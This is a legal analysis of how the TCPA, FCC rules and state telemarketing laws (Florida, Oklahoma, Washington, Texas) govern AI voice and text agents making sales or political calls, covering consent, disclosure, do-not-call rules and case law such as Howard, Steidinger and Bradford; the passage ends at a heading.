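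People For the American Way reports that Judge Collins wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Fitzwater joined. They agreed with Howard that a text message is a call, but decided against him because the committee had not made or initiated that call *using* a prerecorded voice. Nothing played until the recipient chose to listen. Backman and Taub (2026), in *"You Had Me at Hello"–Not at Playback*, attribute this reasoning to the judges' view that Congress was trying to stop the nuisance of answering the phone and immediately hearing a robot.

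The majority also considered phones that play videos automatically, and treated a person who had turned on that setting as having expressly consented to hear the voices in any video files they might receive. TCPAWorld's *ODDBALL* (2026) calls this "absolutely nuts", although the blog's writers usually defend companies against these suits, and points out that the same logic might turn listening to voicemail into consent. The criticism is fair, since someone who changes a phone setting has not given permission to any particular sender.

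Judge Rawlinson dissented. EPIC's *Divided Ninth Circuit Panel Invents “Choose to Listen” Exemption* (2026) summarizes her view that the committee sent the video and the text together, so there was no basis for separating the voice from the call. She also thought the majority had changed the statute's ban on "making" a call with a prerecorded voice into a ban on "beginning" a call with one. EPIC, a privacy organization that filed a brief supporting Howard, had argued that the Act applies even if the recipient has to do something to hear the message.

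Rawlinson's point about the verb is strongest for mobile phones, because § 227(b)(1)(A) uses "make". The rule on residential lines uses "initiate", which fits the majority's reading better. Even so, the majority's result is easier to accept than its account of the phone setting. A silent video in a message thread is less intrusive than a ringing phone and a recorded voice, though a plaintiff could reply that texts interrupt people too.

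Under *Howard*, the roofing company can send an AI voice within the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, without needing consent under this part of § 227(b). The agent could text the woman an audio message that starts only when she presses play, or a number to call if she wants to speak to the company's AI assistant. The FCC agrees on the second approach, saying that the Act's voice rules cover calls a caller makes or initiates, not technology that answers incoming calls. The do-not-call rules and state law may still restrict the text itself.

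*Howard* does not help a company defend an ordinary call from the agent. The woman has to accept the call, but she does so without knowing that a synthetic voice will speak, and the majority said Congress was addressing that nuisance. Whether *Howard* helps with voicemail is less certain. She has to press a button to hear the message, much as Howard did, but the agent has already spoken on a call that the company placed. That is a reasonable basis for distinguishing voicemail from a video file, and a deployer would be unwise to assume that unanswered calls carry no liability.

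A company might also have a salesperson open the call and then hand it to the AI. Backman and Taub read *Howard* as limiting the Act to calls that begin with a recorded voice, which would exempt a handover. But *Howard* concerned a text message that never put a voice on a live call, so the court did not have to consider this arrangement. The called person's agreement to the handover would not by itself solve the problem, because the Act requires *prior* consent, and the FCC requires that consent to be in writing for sales calls.

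### What the call must disclose

If the voice is artificial, the company must follow rules about what the agent says, even when the recipient has consented to the call. The message must begin with the name of the business responsible for the call, which under FCC rules is the name under which the business is registered with the state. The agent must also give a phone number during or after the message. On a telemarketing call, it must offer an automated way to opt out within two seconds of identifying the business. When the recipient opts out this way, the system must record the request and end the call. An agent that introduces itself only as "Amy" and goes straight to the sales pitch breaks these rules.

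None of these federal rules requires the caller to say that the voice belongs to an AI. In August 2024, the FCC proposed requiring three disclosures. The agent would have to announce at the start of each call that it was using AI-generated technology. Businesses seeking consent to artificial-voice calls would have to tell people that these might include AI-generated calls, and businesses seeking consent to autodialed texts would have to mention AI-generated content. The proposed definition of an "AI-generated call" included both speech and text produced by predictive algorithms or large language models.

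The FCC's proposed disclosure for texts would have reached few businesses because it would have applied only to messages sent with an autodialer, and after *Duguid* almost no company that texts its own customers uses one. A texting agent could therefore have continued to pass for a person. The FCC also asked whether existing consents should remain valid and whether a special tone or icon should accompany AI calls.

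The American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC, 2024) objected that the proposal was too broad and would burden campaigns with compliance costs. EPIC supported it, but distinguished a simple appointment reminder from an interactive AI or the clone of a specific person's voice. It thought calls of the latter two kinds were dangerous enough to justify special consent and a disclosure during the call. The distinction is sensible because a person can recognize a recorded appointment reminder without help, but may talk to a fluent agent for several minutes without realizing it is an AI.

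The FCC does not appear to have adopted the proposal. Its draft order for September 2026 revised the rules on withdrawing consent and on bank fraud alerts but did not include AI disclosure. In May 2026, the Quashing Unwanted and Interruptive Electronic Telecommunications Act, the House bill that would require callers to disclose an AI that imitates a human, was still pending in Congress. According to the Congressional Research Service, the bill would also increase fines for certain TCPA violations.

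Some states already require disclosure of AI. California's law on automatic dialing-announcing devices requires a live person to introduce the call before the device plays a prerecorded message, and a 2024 amendment requires that person to say whether the message uses an AI-generated voice. It isn't clear that speech composed during the call counts as a "prerecorded message" under that law. Maine's 2025 chatbot law fits a calling agent better because it covers spoken conversation. It forbids a business to use a chatbot in a way that could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human, unless the business clearly says otherwise. Utah requires a business to disclose that it is using AI when a customer clearly asks. A company calling several states can satisfy most of these rules by having the agent say at the start of every call that it is an AI, but the company would have to handle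 California's live introduction separately.

### The petition to exempt political calls

On August 31, 2026, Club for Growth, a conservative organization that campaigns on economic policy, sought an exception to the consent rule that covers AI voices. It asked the FCC to let callers make noncommercial political calls to mobile phones in an artificial or prerecorded voice without consent. The FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026) noted that the group asked for both a waiver of the FCC's rule and an exemption from the statute. A waiver alone would not have been enough, because the statute itself also requires consent.

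The petition proposed the same conditions that already apply to such calls on landlines, including a limit of three calls in thirty days from the same caller and an automated way to opt out. Club for Growth argued that the existing rules "chill important political speech", according to The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026). The group noted that the FCC had exempted noncommercial landline calls since 1992 and had made exceptions for wireless calls about package deliveries. It wanted to use AI to reach more voters, including in more languages, before the November midterm elections.

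Swenson (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*, that the exemption would have covered both recorded messages and live conversations with a language model. Mekela Panditharatne of the Brennan Center for Justice warned that an AI could make false promises about a candidate during a live conversation. Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among the FCC's three active commissioners, predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation". Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology thought the change would remove a deterrent against deceptive campaigns, even though other laws would still prohibit some misleading messages.

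An earlier case gives Harper's concern some support. In 2020 tens of thousands of people in majority-Black areas received robocalls falsely warning that voting by mail could lead to arrest. The two men responsible, Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman, were fined about $5.1 million under the TCPA. A regulator can win such a case by showing that the callers had no consent, without proving that they lied. The exemption would remove that penalty for callers who stayed within its limits.

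The three-call limit would not protect voters much either, because it applies to each caller separately. In *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms* (National Consumer Law Center), Rouzer (2026) points to the large number of campaigns, political action committees and nonprofits that could each call up to the limit. A caller would also have ten days to honor a request to stop, which is a long time in the last weeks of a campaign.

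Club for Growth replied that its calls would not be robocalls, and that political speech deserves the same treatment as messages about packages and bank accounts. The first claim conflicts with the FCC's definition, which includes any call using an artificial voice. The second is more persuasive, because it is odd for a delivery company to have more freedom than a candidate to call a voter. But people usually expect a call about a package they ordered, and they have no such connection with most political groups.

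If the FCC granted the exemption, its decision would be harder to challenge than the 2024 ruling on AI voices, because Congress expressly allowed the agency to exempt calls to mobile phones that cost the recipient nothing. The First Amendment might still be an obstacle. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), the Supreme Court struck down an exception for collecting debts that the government owned or guaranteed, because the exception favored one subject of speech over others. A business could make a similar objection to an exemption for political calls. The political consultants who sued in *Barr* had wanted the Court to strike down the whole ban on automated calls to mobile phones, but it removed only the exception.

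The FCC took comments on the petition until October 19. It had not ruled by the next day, two weeks before the election, and does not appear to have ruled since. A campaign therefore still needs voters' consent before its AI agent calls their mobile phones, as the FCC's *Political Campaign Robocalls and Robotexts Rules Consumer Guide* explains, but it may call ordinary landlines without consent.

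## Check the rules for texts, do-not-call numbers and state law

If the roofing company had its agent text homeowners instead of calling them, the woman would gain little from § 227(b), and her best claims would come from the do-not-call rules and state law. Those rules also apply to the agent's phone calls, and to a company that avoids the artificial-voice rule by paying people to read an AI's lines aloud.

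### Why most texts fall outside § 227(b)

In *Trim v. Reward Zone USA LLC* (2023), the Ninth Circuit held that promotional texts sent to Lucine Trim did not use an artificial or prerecorded voice, because Congress used "voice" in its ordinary sense of an audible sound. Trim's argument depended on another dictionary sense, a medium of expression, which would include writing, but the court considered that sense metaphorical. A text from an AI agent therefore does not use an artificial or prerecorded voice under the Act, even if it reads like a message from a person.

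Many phones and cars can read a text aloud in a synthetic voice, but this is unlikely to help a plaintiff because her own device supplies the voice. An agent that texts people from a customer list also isn't using an autodialer, so § 227(b) will rarely apply to its texts unless it generates the numbers itself.

### What the do-not-call rules require

The FCC's rules under § 227(c) let people refuse sales calls from everyone or from one company. Someone who puts her number on the National Do Not Call Registry refuses all sales calls except those she has agreed to in writing and those from companies she has recently dealt with. A company can call for eighteen months after a purchase and three months after an inquiry. If the woman asked the roofing company for a quote in January, its agent can call her until April even though her number is on the registry.

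She can also tell the company to stop, whether or not she is on the registry. The company must add her to its own do-not-call list within ten business days and honor the request for five years. Her request also ends the exception for recent customers. A company may make sales calls to anyone only between 8 a.m. and 9 p.m. in the recipient's local time, so an agent that works through the night needs each person's time zone. An area code is a poor guide because people can keep their numbers when they move.

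The rules cover calls and messages that encourage someone to buy, rent or invest in something. An appointment reminder is not a sales call, but it becomes one if the agent also tries to sell something. For example, if the agent calls to confirm Tuesday's inspection and then suggests having the gutters cleaned, the FCC treats the whole call as a solicitation. A deployer that wants to keep its reminders outside the rules has to prevent the agent from improvising offers.

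Only residential subscribers have these rights, but the FCC presumes that a mobile number on the registry is residential. In *Chennette v. Porch.com* (2022), the Ninth Circuit applied that presumption to home improvement contractors who had received texts offering customer leads on phones they used for both work and family. Numbers that an agent collects from the websites of plumbers and electricians may therefore count as residential.

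A private plaintiff needs more than one call in twelve months "by or on behalf of the same entity". An agent can meet that threshold in an afternoon by calling again an hour after nobody answers. The words "on behalf of" also let the woman count calls from different vendors together, so if the roofing company hires two firms and each calls her once, she has received two calls on its behalf. The count is less clear when one software company runs agents for ten roofers and each agent calls her once. No roofer has called twice, so she would have to show that the calls were all "by" the software company.

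### The defense of reasonable procedures

A company that mistakenly calls a number on the do-not-call registry has two overlapping defenses. The Act provides one for callers with reasonable procedures. The FCC's registry rule provides a more specific defense, which requires the company to show that the call was an error and that it routinely follows written procedures, trains its staff, keeps its own do-not-call list, and checks a copy of the registry no more than 31 days old.

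The FCC wrote these requirements for call centers with human staff. For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent to staff training is giving it instructions and testing whether it follows them. But an instruction not to call people on the registry is weak evidence of due care, because a language model has no record of which numbers are on the registry and sometimes fails to follow instructions. A company has a better defense if its calling platform checks every number just before dialing and blocks those on either list.

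The timing of the do-not-call check matters more for an AI agent than for a salesperson with a printed list. Companies often remove numbers on the do-not-call registry before a campaign starts. If the agent later looks up a missing number, or a husband gives it his wife's number, it may dial a number that nobody has checked.

Agents also leave better evidence of stop requests. A salesperson who forgets to write one down may leave no trace of it, but a calling platform often keeps a transcript. If the woman said "please don't ring me again" in the middle of a sentence about her roof and the agent rang again a month later, the transcript proves that she asked. The company can also read its transcripts to find the requests its agent is missing, and if it leaves the agent running after that, it will struggle to describe the next call as an error.

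### Whether a text is a "telephone call"

Section 227(c)(5) lets people sue over a "telephone call" but does not define the phrase. This hardly mattered for years, because the FCC had treated texts as calls since 2003 and trial judges followed it. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that filed a brief on the question, attributes the consensus to a "precedential cascade" in which each court cited the one before. The Supreme Court never decided the point, and in *Duguid* it assumed that the Act covers texts "without considering or resolving" whether it does.

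After *McLaughlin* in June 2025, trial judges no longer had to follow the FCC's reading that a text is a call, and they soon disagreed. Florida's three federal districts split within about two months. The Northern District held that a text is not a telephone call, the Southern District held that it is, citing older cases that had deferred to the FCC, and the Middle District sided with the Northern (Financial Services Perspectives, 2025). Courts in Georgia and Ohio also rejected claims over texts (National Law Review), while courts in Louisiana and southern Texas allowed them (Backman and Taub, 2026, *When Is a Text a Call?*; Guidry, *TEXTS ARE CALLS (AGAIN)*). By one count in McGinley and Scher's *Courts Divided Over Whether Text Messages Are ‘Telephone Calls’ Under TCPA*, about eighteen decisions after *McLaughlin* had treated texts as calls and about eleven had not.

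The first appellate ruling came on July 14, 2026, in *Steidinger v. Blackstone Medical Services*, an Illinois case against a company that sells home sleep tests. The plaintiffs said the company kept texting them after they had replied "STOP" or joined the do-not-call registry. A unanimous Seventh Circuit panel held that they could not sue under § 227(c)(5).

TCPAWorld's *TEXTS ARE NOT CALLS* (2026) sets out Judge Kirsch's reasoning. He began with what "telephone call" meant in 1991, a year before anyone sent a text message. Dictionaries of the time defined a telephone as an instrument for reproducing sounds at a distance, and a text reproduces no sound. He then compared § 227(c)(5), which creates the right to sue, with neighboring provisions, which refer to a "telephone solicitation". The Act defines a solicitation as a "telephone call or message", so Kirsch presumed that Congress had deliberately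 left messages out of § 227(c)(5).

The plaintiffs pointed to the FCC's 2024 rule extending the registry's protection to texts. Kirsch replied that the FCC had made that rule under § 227(c)(3), which uses the broader word "solicitations", so the rule did not help define "telephone call". He also thought the Act's purpose fitted his reading, because Congress had worried in 1991 that sales calls would tie up lines people needed in an emergency, and texts don't do that.

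The difference in wording is Kirsch's best argument, but other judges have drawn the opposite conclusion from it. In *Pero v. Brown-Daub Chevrolet* (2026), according to McGinley and Scher, a federal court in Pennsylvania read "telephone call or message" as a sign that Congress wanted to regulate more than speech. Elsewhere in the Act, § 227(b) forbids a telephone call that uses an artificial voice "to deliver a message", where the message is the content of the call. If Congress used "message" the same way in the definition of a solicitation, its absence from § 227(c)(5) means less than Kirsch thought.

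His definition based on sound is harder to apply to § 227(b), which also forbids autodialed calls to numbers "assigned to a paging service". Many pagers in 1991 only displayed digits, so Congress apparently thought a person could receive a call without hearing anything from the caller. That supports the Ninth Circuit's decision in *Howard*, which treated any attempt to communicate by telephone as a call under § 227(b). The Ninth Circuit relied on the Act's text rather than deference to the FCC, so *McLaughlin* does not undermine the decision.

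Kirsch distinguished *Howard* as a case about § 227(b), and the two decisions are consistent if "call" in that provision is broader than "telephone call" in § 227(c)(5). Cooley's *Seventh Circuit Holds Texts Not ‘Telephone Calls’ Under Key TCPA Provision* (2026) warns that the Seventh Circuit's reasoning could eventually threaten claims over autodialed texts too. That would make little difference to an agent working from a customer list.

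*Steidinger* binds federal courts in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. A company that texts a registered number there still breaks the FCC's rule, and the FCC can still act against it. A state attorney general also has a good argument for suing, because the part of § 227 that lets states sue covers "telephone calls or other transmissions". The recipients have lost only their own federal claim under § 227(c)(5). If the roofing company's agent texts the woman five times and phones her once, she has received one telephone call under the Seventh Circuit's reading and can't sue under the do-not-call provision. A second phone call would give her a claim. In a district that counts texts as calls, she would have had a claim after the second text.

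Zillow, the property listings company, has also argued that its texts were not phone calls and were merely informational, in response to a California woman's proposed class action, according to Law360's *Zillow Seeks Dismissal Of Fresh TCPA Class Action Over Texts*. The argument that they were informational could succeed in any circuit, because the do-not-call rules cover only solicitations.

Lawyers expected *Radvansky v. Kendo Holdings*, an appeal to the Eleventh Circuit from one of the Georgia decisions, to produce the second appellate ruling on § 227(c)(5), but the parties agreed to drop the appeal in July 2026. The *Steidinger* plaintiffs had until mid-October to seek Supreme Court review, unless they got more time, and do not appear to have filed a petition. For now, a company that texts nationwide has to follow the do-not-call rules everywhere, because it usually can't choose where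 its recipients sue.

### State laws that cover what federal law leaves out

The *Steidinger* plaintiffs also sued under a Florida statute. Troutman Pepper Locke notes that the district court declined to hear that claim after dismissing the federal ones, so it never ruled on whether Blackstone had broken Florida law. State statutes often define automation more broadly than *Duguid* does, or cover texts without requiring any automation. Cooley points out that Indiana and Wisconsin, both in the Seventh Circuit, expressly include texts in their telephone sales laws and forbid sending them to numbers on the state do-not-call lists.

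**Florida.** In July 2021, three months after *Duguid*, Florida began requiring written consent for sales calls and texts that used "an automated system for the selection or dialing of telephone numbers". Plaintiffs could sue for $500 or their actual loss, whichever was greater, and a judge could triple the award for a willful or knowing violation. Because of the word "or", the law covered software that only chose numbers, as well as software that only dialed them, even if a person had chosen every one.

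After a wave of class actions, the legislature changed "or" to "and" in May 2023. It also limited the rule to unsolicited sales calls, which leaves out most calls to existing customers. A person can now sue for damages over texts only after replying "STOP" and still receiving texts more than fifteen days later. A texting agent that reliably honors "STOP" therefore removes most of its deployer's risk under this provision.

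Under the amended wording, giving an AI agent more independence makes a violation more likely in Florida, although it makes no difference under *Duguid*. When the sales manager supplies the list and the agent works through it, the company can argue that a person selected the numbers and the system only dialed them. If the agent searches property records and decides which homeowners to contact, it both selects and dials. A company could respond by having an employee approve each batch of numbers, but a court may doubt that someone who approves two hundred names with one click has selected them.

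**Oklahoma.** Oklahoma's act, which took effect in November 2022, copied Florida's 2021 law almost word for word and kept the "or". Automated dialing is therefore enough by itself to require written consent, even when an agent texts from the manager's own list. The remedy is again $500 or the actual loss, with triple damages available for willful or knowing violations. Both states presume that a number with a local area code belongs to a resident, so a company may be liable for a text to someone who moved away years ago unless it can prove where they live.

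Washington's Commercial Electronic Mail Act also forbids sending commercial texts to residents' mobile phones without their clear consent in advance. It applies whatever equipment the sender uses, so even a text that a salesperson types by hand can violate it. In *Wright v. Lyft* (2017), which concerned a text inviting the recipient to try the ride-hailing app, the Washington Supreme Court held that recipients can seek damages through the state's consumer protection act. They did not have to show any actual loss, because the $500 that the statute then set for each text was enough to prove injury.

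Washington also holds liable anyone who assists in sending an unlawful text. Its definition of assistance includes substantial support that enables someone to "formulate, compose, send" the message, which is what a language model does for a texting agent. Whoever assists must know, or consciously avoid knowing, that the sender is breaking or intends to break the consumer protection act. Few model providers will know that about a particular customer, but one that keeps serving a customer after specific complaints would have a weaker defense.

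**Texas.** Since September 1, 2025, Texas has treated sales texts and images as telephone solicitations under a law that requires many sellers to register with the state and post a $10,000 security before soliciting. The legislature also let recipients sue directly under the Deceptive Trade Practices Act for violations of the state's telemarketing laws, and they can recover damages even if they have done so before. The state can seek up to $5,000 per violation of the registration law.

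The Texas law has many exemptions, including one for established businesses that solicit their own customers. In litigation over the amendment, Texas took the position that a business texting only people who have agreed to receive its messages need not register. Private plaintiffs can still argue otherwise, so the state's position is of limited value to a defendant. In a proposed class action in Texas federal court, the plaintiff accuses a Michigan-based law firm and two affiliates of violating both federal and Texas law by using AI-generated calls to find clients, according to Law360's *Mass Tort Firms Hit With Suit Over AI Solicitation Calls*.

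A company that contacts people in other states may argue that federal law overrides these statutes. Section 227(f) expressly preserves stricter state rules for calls within a state but is less clear about interstate calls. The FCC suggested in 2003 that stricter state rules on interstate calls would almost certainly conflict with its own. Courts have mostly been unpersuaded, and since *McLaughlin* they have had even less reason to defer to the FCC.

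### Messaging apps

An agent can also contact people through apps such as WhatsApp, which identify users by phone number but carry messages over the internet. Congress came closest to addressing app messages in 2018, when it extended the ban on false caller ID to texts. It defined a text message to include ordinary SMS and picture messages but exclude most messages between users of the same internet messaging service. The definition applies only to that ban, but it helps a defendant argue that Congress distinguishes app messages from texts.

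A plaintiff could reply that § 227(b) covers a call to "any telephone number assigned to" a cellular service, and that the app uses such a number to find her. This argument is stronger for an AI voice call through an app than for a written message, because her phone rings and a synthetic voice speaks when she answers, which is the nuisance the Act was meant to prevent. But the call goes to her account, which she may have open on a laptop, and the app does not need her cellular number to carry it. A cautious deployer would get the same consent for an AI voice call through an app as for one over the phone network.

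The CAN-SPAM Act, a separate federal statute, governs email, and these telephone rules don't apply to it. The table compares the other channels for an agent that sells something and works from a list of real people.

| Channel | Autodialer and voice rules, § 227(b) | Do-not-call rules, § 227(c) | State law |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI voice call | Written consent needed, because the voice is artificial | Apply; the recipient can sue after more than one call in twelve months | Written consent for automated sales calls in Florida and Oklahoma, with a narrower test in Florida; registration for many sellers in Texas |
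| Text | Usually no consent needed, because there is no voice and no autodialer | Apply under FCC rules; recipients can't sue in the Seventh Circuit, and district courts elsewhere disagree | The same rules in Florida, Oklahoma and Texas; consent needed in Washington however the sender sends it; state do-not-call lists in Indiana and Wisconsin |
| Messaging app | Unsettled; the risk is greatest for AI voice calls | Unsettled; written messages face the same dispute as texts, plus doubt about whether an app message is a telephone message at all | Depends on how each statute defines a call or text |

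## Establish consent and keep track of its withdrawal

The roofing company's agent speaks in an artificial voice, so calling the woman's mobile is unlawful unless she agreed beforehand. In *Van Patten v. Vertical Fitness Group* (2017), the Ninth Circuit treated consent as a defense that the caller has to prove. If the company can't produce a record of her consent, it will probably lose on this issue, even if its manager is sure she said yes.

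### What kind of consent the call needs

For a call that sells nothing, such as an appointment reminder, the Act requires only "prior express consent". The FCC ruled in 1992 that people who knowingly give out their number have in effect invited calls to it, unless they give other instructions. A clinic can therefore use an AI voice to remind a patient who wrote a mobile number on its form. Since *McLaughlin*, a trial judge could take a stricter view, because giving out a number looks more like implied than express consent.

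The FCC has required written consent for sales calls since October 2013. The agreement must include the person's signature and the number to call, and must clearly authorize the seller to advertise to her with an autodialer or an artificial or prerecorded voice. It must also state that she can buy from the seller without agreeing. Ordinary express consent is still enough for health care messages from providers and insurers covered by federal medical privacy law, and for sales calls by tax-exempt nonprofits.

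The woman can sign electronically. Under the federal law on electronic signatures, the FCC accepts a web form, a text reply, a keypress or a voice recording. If she phones the roofing company and its AI agent answers, the agent can read her the disclosures and record her saying yes. It can't collect consent that way on an unsolicited sales call, because it needs her consent before it calls.

The Fifth Circuit rejected the writing requirement in *Bradford v. Sovereign Pest Control* (2026). Bradford had given the company his mobile number when he signed up for a pest-control plan, and he later received prerecorded calls about booking a renewal inspection. He argued that these were sales calls, for which the FCC requires written consent, and that he had never given it. The court held that Congress required "prior express consent" without treating sales calls differently, and that express consent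 can be oral or written. It found that Bradford had consented by giving his number.

The best argument against *Bradford* is that Congress told the FCC to write rules implementing § 227(b), and deciding what counts as proof of consent could be part of that job. The FCC was also responding to a real problem, since a company can easily claim that somebody agreed on the phone. But the Act uses the same phrase, "prior express consent," for every kind of call, and it is hard to read that phrase as requiring a signature for some calls but not others.

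*Bradford* binds federal courts only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, and there are still other reasons to get consent in writing. The Federal Trade Commission's Telemarketing Sales Rule requires a written agreement for prerecorded sales messages, and the do-not-call rules and the Florida and Oklahoma statutes require one for many sales calls. A company that relies on *Bradford* would still need to prove what the person said, and a recording that proved this would usually satisfy the FCC's rule too, if it included the disclosures.

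### Consent covers particular companies and subjects

Laci Satterfield signed up with Nextones to get a free ringtone for her young son and ticked a box agreeing to promotions from "Nextones affiliates and brands". Simon & Schuster, the publisher, later obtained her number through a chain of marketing companies and texted her after midnight to advertise a Stephen King novel. In *Satterfield v. Simon & Schuster* (2009), the Ninth Circuit held that she had not consented to the text, because express consent must be clear and unmistakable and the publisher was neither an affiliate nor a brand of Nextones.

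Bradley Van Patten gave his number to a Wisconsin gym when he joined in 2009, and he canceled within days. Three years later the gym changed its name and texted former members, inviting them to come back. In *Van Patten*, the Ninth Circuit held that his consent covered the texts because they related to the membership for which he had given his number. He could have withdrawn his consent, but canceling his membership did not tell the gym to stop contacting him. The texts predated the writing requirement, which a gym sending them with an autodialer today would also have to meet.

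Consent can sometimes cover calls from a company that the person has never heard of. In *Baisden v. Credit Adjustments* (2016), patients had given their numbers to a hospital, and a debt collector phoned them about bills from the anesthesiologists who had treated them there. The Sixth Circuit found consent because the patients had signed admission forms allowing the hospital to release their information for billing, and the calls were about the treatment for which they had given their numbers.

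Suppose a software company runs calling agents for ten roofers. A homeowner who agrees to calls from the first roofer has not agreed to calls from the second, even if the same agent would make both calls. If the company lets the agent search all ten customer lists for likely buyers, it recreates the facts of *Satterfield*. The company should keep a separate consent record for each client, showing who agreed to that client's calls and about what.

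### Consent bought from a website

Many companies buy their call lists from lead generators, websites that collect people's details and sell them to businesses. For example, a homeowner might fill in a form to compare roofing quotes, and the small print says she agrees to calls from the site's "marketing partners". In a 2022 case about student loan robocalls, the FCC found a partner list with more than 5,000 names, which visitors could see only by following a link.

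The FCC tried to end this practice in 2023. Its rule limited each written consent to a single seller, according to Goodwin's *The FCC Issues Final Rule Formally Eliminating the One-to-One Consent Requirement* (2025). The calls also had to be "logically and topically" related to the website where the person had agreed to them, so consent given on a roofing-quote website would not cover calls about car insurance.

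A trade association of insurance marketers challenged the rule, and the Eleventh Circuit struck it down in *Insurance Marketing Coalition v. FCC* on January 24, 2025, three days before it was due to take effect. Congress had not defined "prior express consent", so the court gave the phrase its common-law meaning, under which a person can clearly agree to hear from several companies on several subjects with a single consent. The court held that the FCC could implement the consent requirement but could not narrow what counted as consent. The court's mandate issued on April 30, and the FCC (2025) restored the earlier wording, effective August 29.

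The ruling allows bundled consent again, but the seller still has to show that the woman clearly agreed to its calls. In *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022), the Ninth Circuit refused to hold website visitors to terms printed in tiny gray type with poorly marked links. That case was about an arbitration clause, but a judge could apply the same reasoning to a consent box. The roofing company should ask its lead generator for the page as the woman saw it, with her entries and the time she made them, because somebody else may have typed her number or a program may have filled in the form.

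### Numbers the agent finds online

An agent that finds the woman's number by searching the web does not have her written consent. She also does not agree to sales calls by appearing in property records, a directory or a data broker's file. She gave her number to someone else for another purpose, if she gave it at all. The FCC's 1992 ruling applies only to people who *knowingly* release their numbers. The agency ruled at the same time that a business could not treat a number as an invitation to call if it had captured the number by caller ID without notice.

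Someone who publishes a number to invite calls may have consented to calls about the subject for which it was published. Suppose a homeowner asks her AI assistant to phone plumbers and find one who can come on Saturday, and it calls the mobile number on a plumber's website using an artificial voice. Under § 227(b), the assistant needs the plumber's consent. There is a good argument that he gave it, because he published the number so that people could ask him for work, and *Van Patten* ties consent to the subject for which the number was given. A marketing company whose agent calls the same number to sell him customer leads cannot make that argument, because he invited calls from people who need a plumber. Outside the Fifth Circuit, the company would also need his written consent.

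### Who can agree on somebody else's behalf

In *Osorio v. State Farm Bank* (2014), a woman applying for car insurance gave the mobile number of Fredy Osorio, who lived with her. The insurer's affiliated bank later had a debt collector call that number about her credit card. The Eleventh Circuit held that she could consent for Osorio only if he had authorized her to do so. Living together did not settle whether he had, so a jury had to decide.

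The same question will arise when people use AI assistants to fill in forms. If the woman asks an assistant to find her three roofing quotes, it may tick a box agreeing to AI sales calls from every partner of the website. Under federal law on electronic signatures, a court can't reject a contract merely because an "electronic agent" helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person. The roofing company would argue that she sent the assistant to the website and is responsible for what it ticked. She would answer that she asked for quotes, not calls, and that consent has to be express. Her argument seems stronger if the box was optional, because the assistant could have requested the quotes without ticking it. No appellate court seems to have ruled on this.

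### When the number changes hands

Phone companies give abandoned numbers to new customers, and the FCC estimated in 2018 that customers give up about 35 million numbers a year. In *Soppet v. Enhanced Recovery Co.* (2012), a debt collector had used an automated dialer to call mobile numbers that AT&T customers had supplied but that now belonged to other people. The collector argued that the "called party", whose consent the Act requires, was the person it meant to reach. The Seventh Circuit held that it was the person who subscribed to the number at the time of the call, so the old customer's consent ended when the number was reassigned.

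The Ninth Circuit reached the same result in *N.L. v. Credit One Bank* (2020), which concerned calls to a child's phone about a stranger's credit card. The bank had meant to call its customer, who had given it the number, but the court held that the bank's intention did not matter.

Easterbrook suggested that a caller could have a person dial first, look up the number's current owner, or get a promise of compensation from whoever supplied the list. An AI agent can't make that first call in the person's place, because if it asks "Am I speaking to Mr. Diaz?" and someone else has answered, it has already made an artificial-voice call without the listener's consent. A company could instead send a text asking whether the number still belongs to Diaz, since § 227(b) rarely applies to texts sent from a customer list.

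The FCC also runs a Reassigned Numbers Database, which opened in November 2021. Phone companies must report disconnected numbers to it each month and wait at least 45 days before reassigning them. A caller enters a customer's number and a date on which it knew the customer could be reached there. The database then returns "yes", "no" or "no data" to indicate whether the number has been disconnected since that date. If a "no" turns out to be wrong, the caller is not liable for the resulting call, provided it can prove that it checked the latest version.

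This protection, known as a safe harbor, doesn't cover an answer of "no data". It also doesn't help if the customer wrote down the wrong digit, because the database would correctly report that nobody had given up that number. A calling platform can run the check automatically before each call, but the company has to supply a reliable date, and an agent that copies numbers from old emails may not have one. When somebody says "wrong number", the agent should remove the number from the list at once, since the company can no longer claim to believe it has consent.

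### Whether a person can take consent back

The Act provides for consent but doesn't mention withdrawing it. In *Gager v. Dell Financial Services* (2013), the Third Circuit ruled that Ashley Gager could withdraw her consent at any time. She had given Dell her mobile number when she applied for credit, and then fell behind on her payments. She wrote to Dell asking it to stop phoning her about the account, and Dell made about forty automated calls in the next three weeks. The court reasoned that people can ordinarily take consent back at common law, and that nothing in the Act suggested Congress wanted a different rule. The ruling still allowed Dell to have an employee dial her number.

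The Second Circuit found an exception in *Reyes v. Lincoln Automotive Financial Services* (2017). Alberto Reyes leased a car under a contract in which he agreed to automated calls. He stopped paying and said he then wrote to the company to withdraw his consent. The company went on to leave him hundreds of prerecorded messages. The court reasoned that *Gager* concerned permission that a person had given freely, while Reyes's permission was a term of his lease, and one party to a contract can't remove a term without the other's agreement. The Eleventh Circuit followed *Reyes* in *Medley v. Dish Network* (2020).

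*Reyes* treats consent as part of a bargain, and a lender that gave something in return for the right to make automated calls has a fair argument for keeping it. But the customer didn't negotiate that term, and any company could use a standard contract to take away the right to revoke consent that *Gager* recognized. The exception should matter less for sales calls, because the FCC forbids sellers to require consent to those calls as a condition of a purchase. The roofing company couldn't put such a term in its repair contract and then refuse to let the woman opt out.

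In 2015, the FCC ruled that people could withdraw consent in any clear and reasonable way. The D.C. Circuit upheld that ruling in *ACA International*, but left open whether a caller and a recipient could agree on a particular method. The FCC (2024) later wrote the principle into its regulations and gave callers at most ten business days to comply. Certain words in a text reply, such as "stop", "quit" and "cancel", always counted as withdrawal, and other words could count too, as the law firm Wiley explains in *FCC Extends Limited Waiver for Part of the TCPA Consent Revocation Rule*. Callers could not insist on one method, according to the text quoted in TCPAWorld's *WOAH!!!!!: FCC Issues Stay of Worst Parts of TCPA Revocation Ruling* (2025).

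The 2024 rules also required companies to apply one opt-out to all their automated calls and texts that need consent. A bank customer who replied "stop" to a payment reminder would have ended those calls and texts from every department. The FCC suspended this requirement before it was due to start in April 2025, and in January 2026 it extended the suspension until January 31, 2027. The rest of the rules took effect.

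### The FCC's 2026 order

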